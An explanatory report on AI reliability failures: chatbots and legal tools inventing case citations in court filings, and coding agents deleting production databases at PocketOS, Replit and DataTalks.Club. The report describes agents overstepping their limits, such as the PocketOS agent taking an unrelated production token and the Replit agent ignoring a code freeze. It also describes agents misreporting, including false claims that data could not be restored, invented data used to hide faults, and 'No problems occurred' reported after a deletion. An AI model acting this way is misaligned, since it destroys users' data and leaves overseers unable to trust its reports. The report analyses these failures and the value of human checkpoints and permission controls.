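# Reliability failures of AI agents at work: invented legal citations, deleted databases and the case for human checkpoints

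## How AI agents act, and where a person can check them

Language models are programs that generate text by predicting what comes next in a sequence of words. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on them, as are AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps with some independence. Lawyers use these systems for research and drafting, and software companies let them write code and run commands. Both uses have led to serious accidents. In 2023, lawyers in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. In 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of the company PocketOS and its backups in about nine seconds, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of 695 incidents (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Both the brief and the deletion command looked ordinary, and both took effect before anyone had checked them.

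### The agent loop

An AI agent's text can set off actions, whereas a chatbot's reader decides what to do with its text. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on the software-hosting site GitHub, defines such an agent as a language model "running in a loop with tool access" towards a goal.

The model cannot run anything by itself. It emits a tool call, a piece of structured text that requests a single action, such as running a command, editing a file or querying a database. A separate program around the model, the harness, reads the request and carries it out. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a harness with the model Claude inside it, and OpenAI's Codex works the same way. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) writes the loop out as a ten-line algorithm, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes it in prose. With the permission steps filled in, it goes like this:

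1. The user types a request. The harness sends it to the model, along with standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model returns text. If the text contains no tool call, the harness shows it to the user as the final answer and the loop ends.
3. If there is a tool call, the harness compares it with its permission rules, which are settings that allow or forbid particular tools and commands, or require a question first. In Claude Code a rule that denies beats a rule that asks, and a rule that asks beats a rule that allows.
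4. Where the rules require it, the harness shows a permission prompt: a request that the user allow or deny this one tool call before it runs.
5. The harness executes the call, usually with the same access to the machine that the user has.
6. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which produces its next output. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message where the result would have been, and it typically tries another route or reports that it cannot proceed.

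In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks the model to fix the failing tests in a file. The first tool call runs the tests and returns three failures, and the next calls read the two relevant files. The model then makes an edit and runs the tests again. They pass, and it closes with a sentence of plain text. This session is short, but others run to hundreds of rounds, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which examines the damage that agents have done to users' files.

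Many tool calls run without a person checking them. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, describes several layers of permission checks in the two best-known, Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code checks a call against fixed patterns, then uses a language model to classify its risk, then shows the user a dialog. Helper agents started by a main agent skip the dialog. Codex uses fixed rules and a model reviewer, and the operating system enforces additional limits. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews most actions and the user sees few prompts.

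When a prompt does appear, it shows the command, and the user has to work out the effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

### What an agent can reach

The harm one tool call can do depends on which systems it can reach. Software companies keep the production system, the live one that customers use, separate from a staging system, which is a copy for testing. A mistaken deletion in staging creates some repair work, but the same command in production can take the service down or erase customers' records.

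Staging and production are often separated only by a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system. The system checks the credential but not the purpose it is used for, so an agent that finds a production key during a staging task can act on production. Backups, the copies of data that a company keeps for recovery, help only if the same key cannot delete them.

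Two long-standing ideas from computer security limit what an agent can reach. Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. A program that compiles a weekly sales report, for example, needs to read the sales table but not to change or delete it. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, networks and systems a program can reach. Zhong and colleagues looked at six major harnesses and found that most either leave the sandbox off by default or offer to rerun a command outside it when the command fails inside. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it.

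Wide access matters most when an agent overreaches, that is, does more than the user asked for or authorized. In one of the milder cases that Wang and colleagues collected, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

### Why a false statement can look like a true one

Training adjusts a language model until its output resembles the text it learned from. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains that models learn grammar, spelling and format well because these recur constantly and follow patterns. Training is worse at teaching facts such as a stranger's birthday, which follow no pattern. A model whose training text lacked that birthday can still produce a plausible date.

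A legal citation combines a common pattern with one-off facts. *In re Bernal, 207 F.3d 595 (9th Cir. 2000)* gives a case name, a volume number, the abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. Citations to federal appeals cases share that format, so a model learns it easily. But the model can't work out from the format which case begins on page 595 of volume 207, just as it can't work out a person's birthday from the way dates are written. It can therefore produce a correctly formatted but fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a case, quotation or source that does not exist.

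The mathematical argument goes through a simpler task. Mix valid texts and errors half and half, and ask a classifier to tell them apart. Any language model can do this job if one counts a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. For birthdays the two subtractions are small, since each right date has 364 wrong ones beside it. In a simplified setting the bound has a memorable form: the model errs on at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, expect errors on a fifth of them or more. This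 holds even for training text without a single mistake, though it describes only the first stage of training, and later stages bring the errors down.

Language models still give false answers, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how developers score the models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On the question set SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave wrong answers more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that such errors are avoidable, since a model can abstain.

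In law, models often choose an answer even when none of the options is right. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) used 5,314 passages from court opinions, each with a blank where the court had stated the holding of a cited case, meaning its ruling on a point of law. The model had to pick the right holding from a list. For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, and the list included the option that none applied. Six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. They were mostly small, cheap models on their lowest reasoning setting, so stronger ones may well do better.

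Legal research products address the problem with retrieval. The program searches a database of real documents and passes what it finds to the model, which uses it to write an answer. The model no longer has to produce a case name from training alone, and the user can open the source. But the search can miss the right document, and the model, which still writes in the same way, can misread the one it gets. Demir, drawing on earlier evaluations, puts errors at 17% to 33% of queries for commercial legal tools with retrieval and at least 58% for general-purpose models.

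*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI answered 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. The tools made some errors because their searches missed statutes and others because they misread exceptions. The scores may be slightly too low because the government's answer key had gaps, which the researchers corrected only when scoring a third tool, a research system called STARA.

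Retrieval also leaves errors that are harder to spot. A database lookup exposes a case that does not exist, but *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) notes that it can miss a real case that the text misdescribes. Somebody has to read the case to catch that error. One public tracker that Demir cites lists 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, and in 933 of them a real authority was cited for a proposition it does not support.

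### False statements and destructive actions

A false statement does harm when someone relies on it. An invented case in a legal draft hurts nobody until a lawyer files the draft, so there is time to check it first. Even after filing, others can still find the error in the text. Wang and colleagues describe an A$440,000 report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department, which contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm spotted them after publication.

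A destructive action does its harm when it runs, so reviewing it afterwards cannot prevent the damage, and recovery depends on whether a copy survives. In 40% of the publicly reported cases of file damage that Zhong and colleagues could classify by outcome, the loss was partly or wholly permanent. A person therefore has to check the action before it takes effect. Wang and colleagues counted 60 incidents in which the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it, and in 54 of them the system was acting with high autonomy. Their data come from public incident databases and cannot be used to estimate how common such failures are, but the pattern is what one would expect from agents that work faster than people read.

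The two kinds of failure sometimes overlap. Software can publish a statement before any person has read it. Apple's software, for example, once published a news summary naming the winner of a darts championship before the final had taken place. Leaking a password destroys nothing, but it can't be undone, so the check has to come beforehand, as it does for deletions. An agent's false statement can also hide its own destructive action. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

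Most of the citation cases involve chatbots and research tools rather than autonomous agents. Someone asks a question, copies the answer into a document, signs it and files it. Afane and colleagues, writing when the worldwide count was a little over four hundred cases, traced them largely to consumer chatbots and much less to commercial legal research platforms. Commercial tools have since appeared in court cases too. Demir mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which a person who had written several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The court cases are therefore evidence about how people check finished text when they have ample time, and applying that evidence to the approval of an agent's commands requires some care.

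### Where a person can step in

A human checkpoint is any point at which work stops until a person has reviewed a command, a plan or a finished document. (Anthropic's documentation instead uses "checkpoint" for a saved state of the files.) A person can intervene at five points, but by the last one it is too late to stop anything.

| Position | What the person reviews | Effect on a fabricated citation | Effect on a deletion |
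|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | The request, the credentials, the permission rules | Small | Rules it out, if the agent holds no credential that permits it |
| At the plan | A written proposal, before any change | Small, unless the plan lists its sources | Catches it, if the plan mentions it |
| At each action | One tool call | Small, since the text is still unfinished | Catches it, if the person understands the command |
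| At the finished product | The brief, the report, the code | Catches it, if the person looks up and reads the sources | Too late, unless the system has held the change back |
| After the event | Logs, complaints, damage | Allows a correction | Allows recovery, if a backup survives |

Before a task starts, a person can limit an agent with a permission rule or a written instruction. The harness enforces the rule whatever the model outputs, whereas an instruction such as "do not touch the database" only adds text to the model's input. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that early instructions can get lost when the harness condenses a long conversation.

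People also behave differently at different checkpoints. Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent reads and searches, then proposes changes without editing the source files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, which partly justifies the low rejection rate. But users receive dozens or hundreds of prompts, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after answering many of them.

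Whether a person can undo an agent's action depends largely on what the agent changed. Claude Code saves files before it edits them, so a user can restore the earlier version. It cannot do the same for a remote database or a deployment.

Any reviewer, human or automatic, can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions the reviewer lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions the reviewer blocks. A reviewer that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero but is useless, because the agent cannot do any work.

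There are three main proposals for preventing the harm. The first is to have a person approve each consequential action before it runs. The second is to have an automatic checker review every action, because it applies the same scrutiny to the hundredth command as to the first. The third is to limit what the agent can reach and make its changes reversible, so that a bad action does little damage even if every reviewer misses it. A company can combine these approaches. Anthropic, for example, made automatic review its default but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

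## Invented case law in court filings

Someone must sign every filing in a US federal court, and that signature serves as a human checkpoint. Under a procedural rule called Rule 11, it certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry and believes the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. This checkpoint failed more than once in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first famous case of AI-invented law.

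### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

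Judge P. Kevin Castel's June 2023 sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca* describes how Steven Schwartz then did the research. Schwartz normally practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family and thought it was a kind of "super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and it returned a general argument without any cases. He then asked for case law, for "specific holdings" and for "more cases", and ChatGPT made them up. In the prompts Castel quotes, Schwartz never asks whether such a case exists.

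One invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number, three named appeals judges and a correctly formatted citation, which led to a real but unrelated decision. The invented opinion began with a claim over a man's death, then turned into a claim by a passenger who had missed his flight because of overbooking. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", but Schwartz had only excerpts when he wrote the brief.

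Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of them, and LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. In April Castel ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, and they submitted more invented text. Schwartz admitted on 25 May that the cases had come from ChatGPT, three weeks after Castel first ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions.

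Schwartz's screenshots show that he asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and was told that it was, and that Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial law databases, carried it. It is not clear when he asked. His May affidavit suggested that ChatGPT had reassured him before he gave the cases to the court. In June he dated the exchange to after Castel's order of 4 May, when he already suspected the truth, and Castel counted the changing story against him. ChatGPT's answer could not have verified the case, because the same model had produced the citation. Schwartz's own failed search for the full *Varghese* decision was better evidence, but he assumed that the decision was unpublished or hard to access, and testified that he "just never thought it could be made up."

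Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to their client and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith and said the record would look quite different if they had owned up in March or April.

Castel attached the fake case, *Varghese*, to his order as a warning, and both Westlaw and Lexis at first loaded its full text, with links from its citations to other fake cases, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The publishers replaced the text with an image within days.

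### Three kinds of error

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI-generated errors, lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases in the *Mata* filing. According to Castel, only two of the real authorities in the filing gave its arguments any support.

Nonexistent cases are the easiest of these errors to catch, because anyone can type a citation into a database. In *Suday v. Suday*, decided in January 2026, a Texas appeals court could find almost none of the case law cited in a brief from a litigant without a lawyer, and Charlotin lists six fabrications. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup from the non-profit Free Law Project and a version for developers that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million on record. A fake citation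 can lead to a real page in a real volume, as the one for *Varghese* did, and the person checking can then detect it only by comparing the case names.

An invented quotation from a real case passes that lookup because the case exists. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), John Farris asked the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn a sentencing increase he had received for leading others in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, quoted an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, as holding that "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient." *Washington* is real, but it doesn't contain that sentence, and the judges could find nothing like it in any other authority. Two other quotations in the brief were also invented. To catch this kind of error, a checker has to search the full opinion for the quoted words.

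A real case cited for something it does not support can pass both checks, because the case exists and the brief need not quote it. Howe wrote that the court in *Washington* had reversed an increase like Farris's, when it had upheld one. Checking the outcome would have exposed that mistake. His use of another real case, *United States v. Anthony*, was harder to detect as wrong. The court in *Anthony* did cancel an increase, as Howe wrote, but on a narrow point about counting that had nothing to do with Farris. The defendant there had even conceded that he supervised others. Someone who checked only the citation and the outcome would have approved Howe's use of the case, because the mistake was apparent only from the court's reasoning.

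Hicks lists "a careful read of the cited case" as the remedy for misstated cases, and offers no tool to replace it. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same problem in the AI tools in Westlaw and Lexis. Asked about temporary insanity in Missouri, a tool might give a sensible-sounding answer but cite a case that, when read, does not support it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the authority supports it in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and at that stage of the case. A decision that a higher court has since overturned fails this test even if the brief describes it accurately.

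The Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, observed in February that AI errors in filings are now often false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases. Invented cases still dominated the record up to mid-December 2025, according to Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). But judges and opponents find invented cases far more easily than misdescribed ones, so the record probably undercounts the misdescribed ones.

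*Farris* also shows how little some kinds of human review achieve. Howe's draft came from CoCounsel, the AI platform in Westlaw, a research service that lawyers have long trusted. A staff member uploaded the trial court documents and had the program write a first draft. The judges' first clue was the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". Howe worked on that file for six hours, by his own account supplementing the draft, but he left all three false quotations in place. A word search would have exposed each of them. The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, replaced him and referred him for possible discipline.

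### How large the record is

Charlotin, a French legal scholar, told Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that he started the database in April 2025 to find out whether such errors were really a problem. The database has grown quickly since.

| Date | Cases worldwide | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Late January 2026 | 912 | |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | |
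| Early June 2026 | 1,545 | 1,058 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 1,492 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | |

The January and May figures come from the database's own page. For June, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) recorded the worldwide total, and the UNC Law Library recorded the American total. The October figures come from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The newest figure comes from Robert. American cases make up about two-thirds of the October total, but this does not show that Americans make more of these errors. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is especially strong because court information is easier to get there.

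A case enters the database when a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on AI-generated falsehoods. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Not all 2,334 cases led to punishment, because the database also includes cases that ended in only a warning.

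Charlotin's count includes an error only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. An error goes uncounted if the opponent never looks up the citation or the case settles before anyone does. A UNC Law Library author who read many of the decisions found it "somewhat chilling" that they cover only the people who got caught.

The trend is also hard to judge because decisions often enter the database long after courts issue them. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin largely credits the fall to better AI models and tools. Between 10 October and 23 November, the total rose by 150, which is more than the 117 cases logged for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. Late additions also raised the 2025 figures. The January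 list of 912 included at least fifty decisions from that month, leaving at most about 860 from earlier years, while Demir's October figures imply 939. Late additions of 16% would bring the third quarter of 2026 level with the second.

Even so, some of the slowdown is probably real. The database grew by about five cases a day between early June and 10 October, and by about three and a half a day over the following six weeks. Unless Charlotin was searching less thoroughly, courts were reporting fewer cases. The record is fairly good evidence that the number of new cases levelled off after the rapid growth of 2025, but weaker evidence that it declined.

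None of these figures gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If there were 37,600 such filings in the third quarter, the 376 cases would mean that courts caught an error in one in a hundred, but with 3.76 million filings it would be one in ten thousand. The number of filings prepared with AI has almost certainly been rising. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI use is growing while the number of cases holds steady, the rate of detected errors is falling, though this could also happen because errors are becoming harder to detect. Charlotin does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered."

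### Who files them

Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers, roughly 60% to 40%, in data it downloaded on 12 October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally classed 64% of his British entries as self-represented, 18% as involving lawyers or their firms, and the rest as mixed or unclear. Lee's collection includes suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that its percentages do not show which group makes more errors.

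Lawyers account for too large a share of the cases for ignorance of the law to be the whole explanation. Vaquill counts only 18 American entries involving lawyers from 2023 and 2024 combined, but 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026. Government lawyers appear as well. In November 2026, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post by guestposter, quoted a Guardian report on a senior Crown prosecutor in England who had cited an imaginary precedent. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, so the prosecutor may never have opened a chatbot.

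The most detailed study of the lawyers is *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford. It examines the firms behind 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, covering June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than a thousand lawyers. The filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases.

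Pfefferkorn suggests that heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff make AI tools attractive to small practices and leave them less time for checking. That is plausible, but the 90% figure can't establish it without data on what share of all court filings comes from small firms and how often large firms catch their own errors before filing. Pfefferkorn also had to guess in some cases whether a lawyer worked alone.

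Courts usually do not record which AI tool was involved. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases name one. ChatGPT appears in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in six, Anthropic's Claude in five and Lexis's tools in three. A year later, Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. About 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product made for lawyers. Legal products therefore account for a sizable minority of the cases where the tool is known, and a firm that banned only ChatGPT would leave a good part of the problem in place.

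### Tests of legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Varun Magesh and colleagues, is the best-known test of whether retrieval keeps legal research products accurate. Its title refers to the marketing of some of the products. The researchers preregistered the study, fixing their method before they saw any results. According to Pfefferkorn, they tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Ask Practical Law AI and the general-purpose model GPT-4. Demir's error range for commercial tools, 17% to 33% of queries, comes from this study.

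Those percentages from Magesh and colleagues cover both incorrect answers and "misgrounded" ones, in which the cited source does not support the statement. An answer could fail even if every case in it was real, so the percentages are not rates of invented cases. Subtracting them from the 58% or more that Demir gives for general-purpose models would not show the benefit of the database search, because the 58% comes from a separate study. The products Magesh and colleagues tested also date from the GPT-4 period, several generations of models ago.

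The two commercial tools that Afane and colleagues later tested did badly on yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law. These results don't simply update the earlier ones, because the questions covered one technical field and a wrong yes or no is a different failure from an unsupported citation. Demir cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. This is evidence against assuming that each new model will invent fewer citations, but it is weak evidence about current models, because OpenAI has released stronger ones since GPT-5.1.

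A 2026 test by the legal AI company Harvey is closer to present practice. Harvey had AI models write briefs using case law and federal court records from the Free Law Project's archives, and in part of the test the models could search for cases themselves. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to concede, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. The cases they cited in these mistakes were real. This fits both Charlotin's view that better tools have reduced the crude errors and the Fifth Circuit's remark about subtler ones. A lawyer who only looked up the citations would catch none of the errors Harvey found.

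Research products can still lead a careful person to a case that does not exist. In *Gharavi v. Google*, decided in January 2026, a declaration to a California federal court cited a non-existent Wisconsin criminal case, and Charlotin's database lists Bloomberg Law, another subscription service, as the source. The judge considered the error inadvertent and imposed no sanction. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) summarises Charlotin's comparison of vendors' past and present marketing, which found that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

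### Fabricated references outside law

Courts are unusually good at exposing false citations because each side has a reason to check the other's. Consultancy reports have no opposing side to check them, and the errors in Deloitte's A$440,000 report for the Australian government came out only after publication. The firm then admitted using generative AI and agreed to refund part of the fee, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2025). *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, June 2026) describes a similar embarrassment at another large consultancy.

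The best measurement of invented citations comes from science, where researchers can check every reference in a body of papers without waiting for a reader to complain. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the medical archive PubMed Central and three preprint servers, which host papers before journals review them. The number of non-existent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. They were spread thinly over many papers, but were more common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small teams of early-career authors.

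If that estimate covers only the audited papers, more than about one in 750 references from 2025 were fabricated, because the 111 million references also include earlier years. Preprint moderators and journal reviewers caught only a fraction of the fabricated references.

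## Agents that deleted databases and files

Lawyers usually have days or weeks to check a brief before they file it, but the PocketOS agent deleted the company's live data with a single request in about nine seconds. Most of what the public knows about such deletions comes from the people who lost the data, some of whom wrote hastily and angrily. Where a vendor has replied, the two sides tend to agree on what happened but not on who was at fault.

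### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest account comes from its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post on X from the day after the deletion. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with a cloud provider called Railway. Crane gives this sequence:

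1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It looked for another credential and found a Railway token in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send a request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The request was to delete a volume, which is a unit of storage.
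4. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the production database.
5. The volume's backups disappeared along with it.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which prints the same request. The request contained the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and an identifier beginning 3d2c42fb. It did not include the word "production", so a person shown the command would have had to look up the identifier to learn what it referred to.

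Someone deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to cancel. The agent used an older API route that had no such delay. Abdelwahab explains that the API treated the request like one from a company's automated scripts, whose developers expect a command sent with a valid token to run. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

The deletion hurt people who had never used the agent. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of their bookings. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, the newest it could recover, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some of PocketOS's new customers were missing from its database, but the payment system kept billing them.

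The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April, the date given in Crane's post and in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The ABC News report by Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, implies Saturday by calling Sunday "the day after the initial incident". But Crane published his post on Saturday and wrote in it that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon.

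They also disagree on how much PocketOS lost. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". That matches Crane's first post, written after he had waited more than 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether it could recover anything. His customers were already working from the old backup by then, so 30 hours is a poor measure of the outage. But Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered all the data, and Crane confirmed the recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) also describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

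Both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes. Those 30 minutes began when the two men got in touch directly. Crane says he had publicly notified Cooper earlier, within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quotes a reply. Leib dates the news of the recovery to Sunday, but the post that Tom's Hardware reproduces is dated Monday, perhaps because of time zones. PocketOS was therefore without its recent data for about two days or longer.

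PocketOS's customers got their records back because Railway had a copy that PocketOS did not know about. Crane had reasonably concluded that the backups were gone, since he quotes Railway's documentation as warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the website and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. Neither account makes clear which copy Railway used.

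Crane and Railway also disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that each one worked as a master key. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access, including narrower ones limited to a single project or environment, and says that this token had the widest. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. Both sides may be partly right. A project token would have limited its holder to one project, but Crane also objected that a token created for managing domains could delete storage at all. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that users log in to through Railway.

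Cursor's part is harder to judge. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was back, and ABC News had asked both for comment. Crane quotes Cursor's published advice that people should approve privileged operations, but he doesn't say in his post whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. It is therefore unclear whether somebody clicked through a permission prompt or none appeared, though Railway's API required no confirmation.

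### Replit, July 2025

Nine months earlier, an agent had deleted the software investor Jason Lemkin's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin, who founded the business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests, and posting about it on X as he went. Before the deletion, he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may alter the software, and told the agent to change nothing.

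The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and Lemkin complained afterwards that Replit gave him no way to enforce it. The agent was also working directly on the live data because Replit did not yet separate development and production databases by default.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, because Replit's rollback feature did not cover it. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. He also said that the agent had covered up faults earlier in the project by inventing data, including a table of about 4,000 made-up people.

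Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and did not blame the user. He announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, an easier way to restore from backups, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev saw the command that would destroy his database before his agent ran it, and he allowed it because the stated reason sounded right. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering to a community of more than 100,000 learners, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. His own post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026), is the most useful account of these incidents because it lists his mistakes in order.

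The deletion involved Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems according to a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, a list of the real servers and databases it manages. The command `terraform plan` shows what would change, `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` removes everything on the list.

On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Claude had advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he had put both in the same Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

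Grigorev had recently changed computers, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one, so Terraform treated the course platform as if it did not exist and began building everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but it had already created some duplicates. He told Claude to find the duplicates and delete only those, using Amazon's command-line tool.

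Meanwhile, he copied his Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He did not notice that Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. The agent then reported that it could not finish the job with Amazon's tool and would run `terraform destroy`, which it called "cleaner and simpler". That would have been true with the state file from an hour earlier, but with the file from the old computer in place, the command removed the database, the servers and the network around them.

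A small setup mistake on a new laptop left Terraform without its state file, which caused it to build too much. Terraform deleted the production system only after the correct file was restored, because that file listed the production system. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake but leaves out the restored file's role.

Grigorev's timeline describes the command as "auto-approve", an option that skips Terraform's usual confirmation prompt. Without that option, Terraform would have listed what it was about to destroy and waited for someone to type "yes".

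The deletion also removed the automated backups. Grigorev could see in Amazon's event log that a backup had been made at 2 a.m. that day, but he could not open it. Around midnight he paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and within the hour support staff had found a copy that he could not see. Amazon restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. The platform stored two and a half years of homework, projects and scores, including one table with 1,943,200 rows of course answers.

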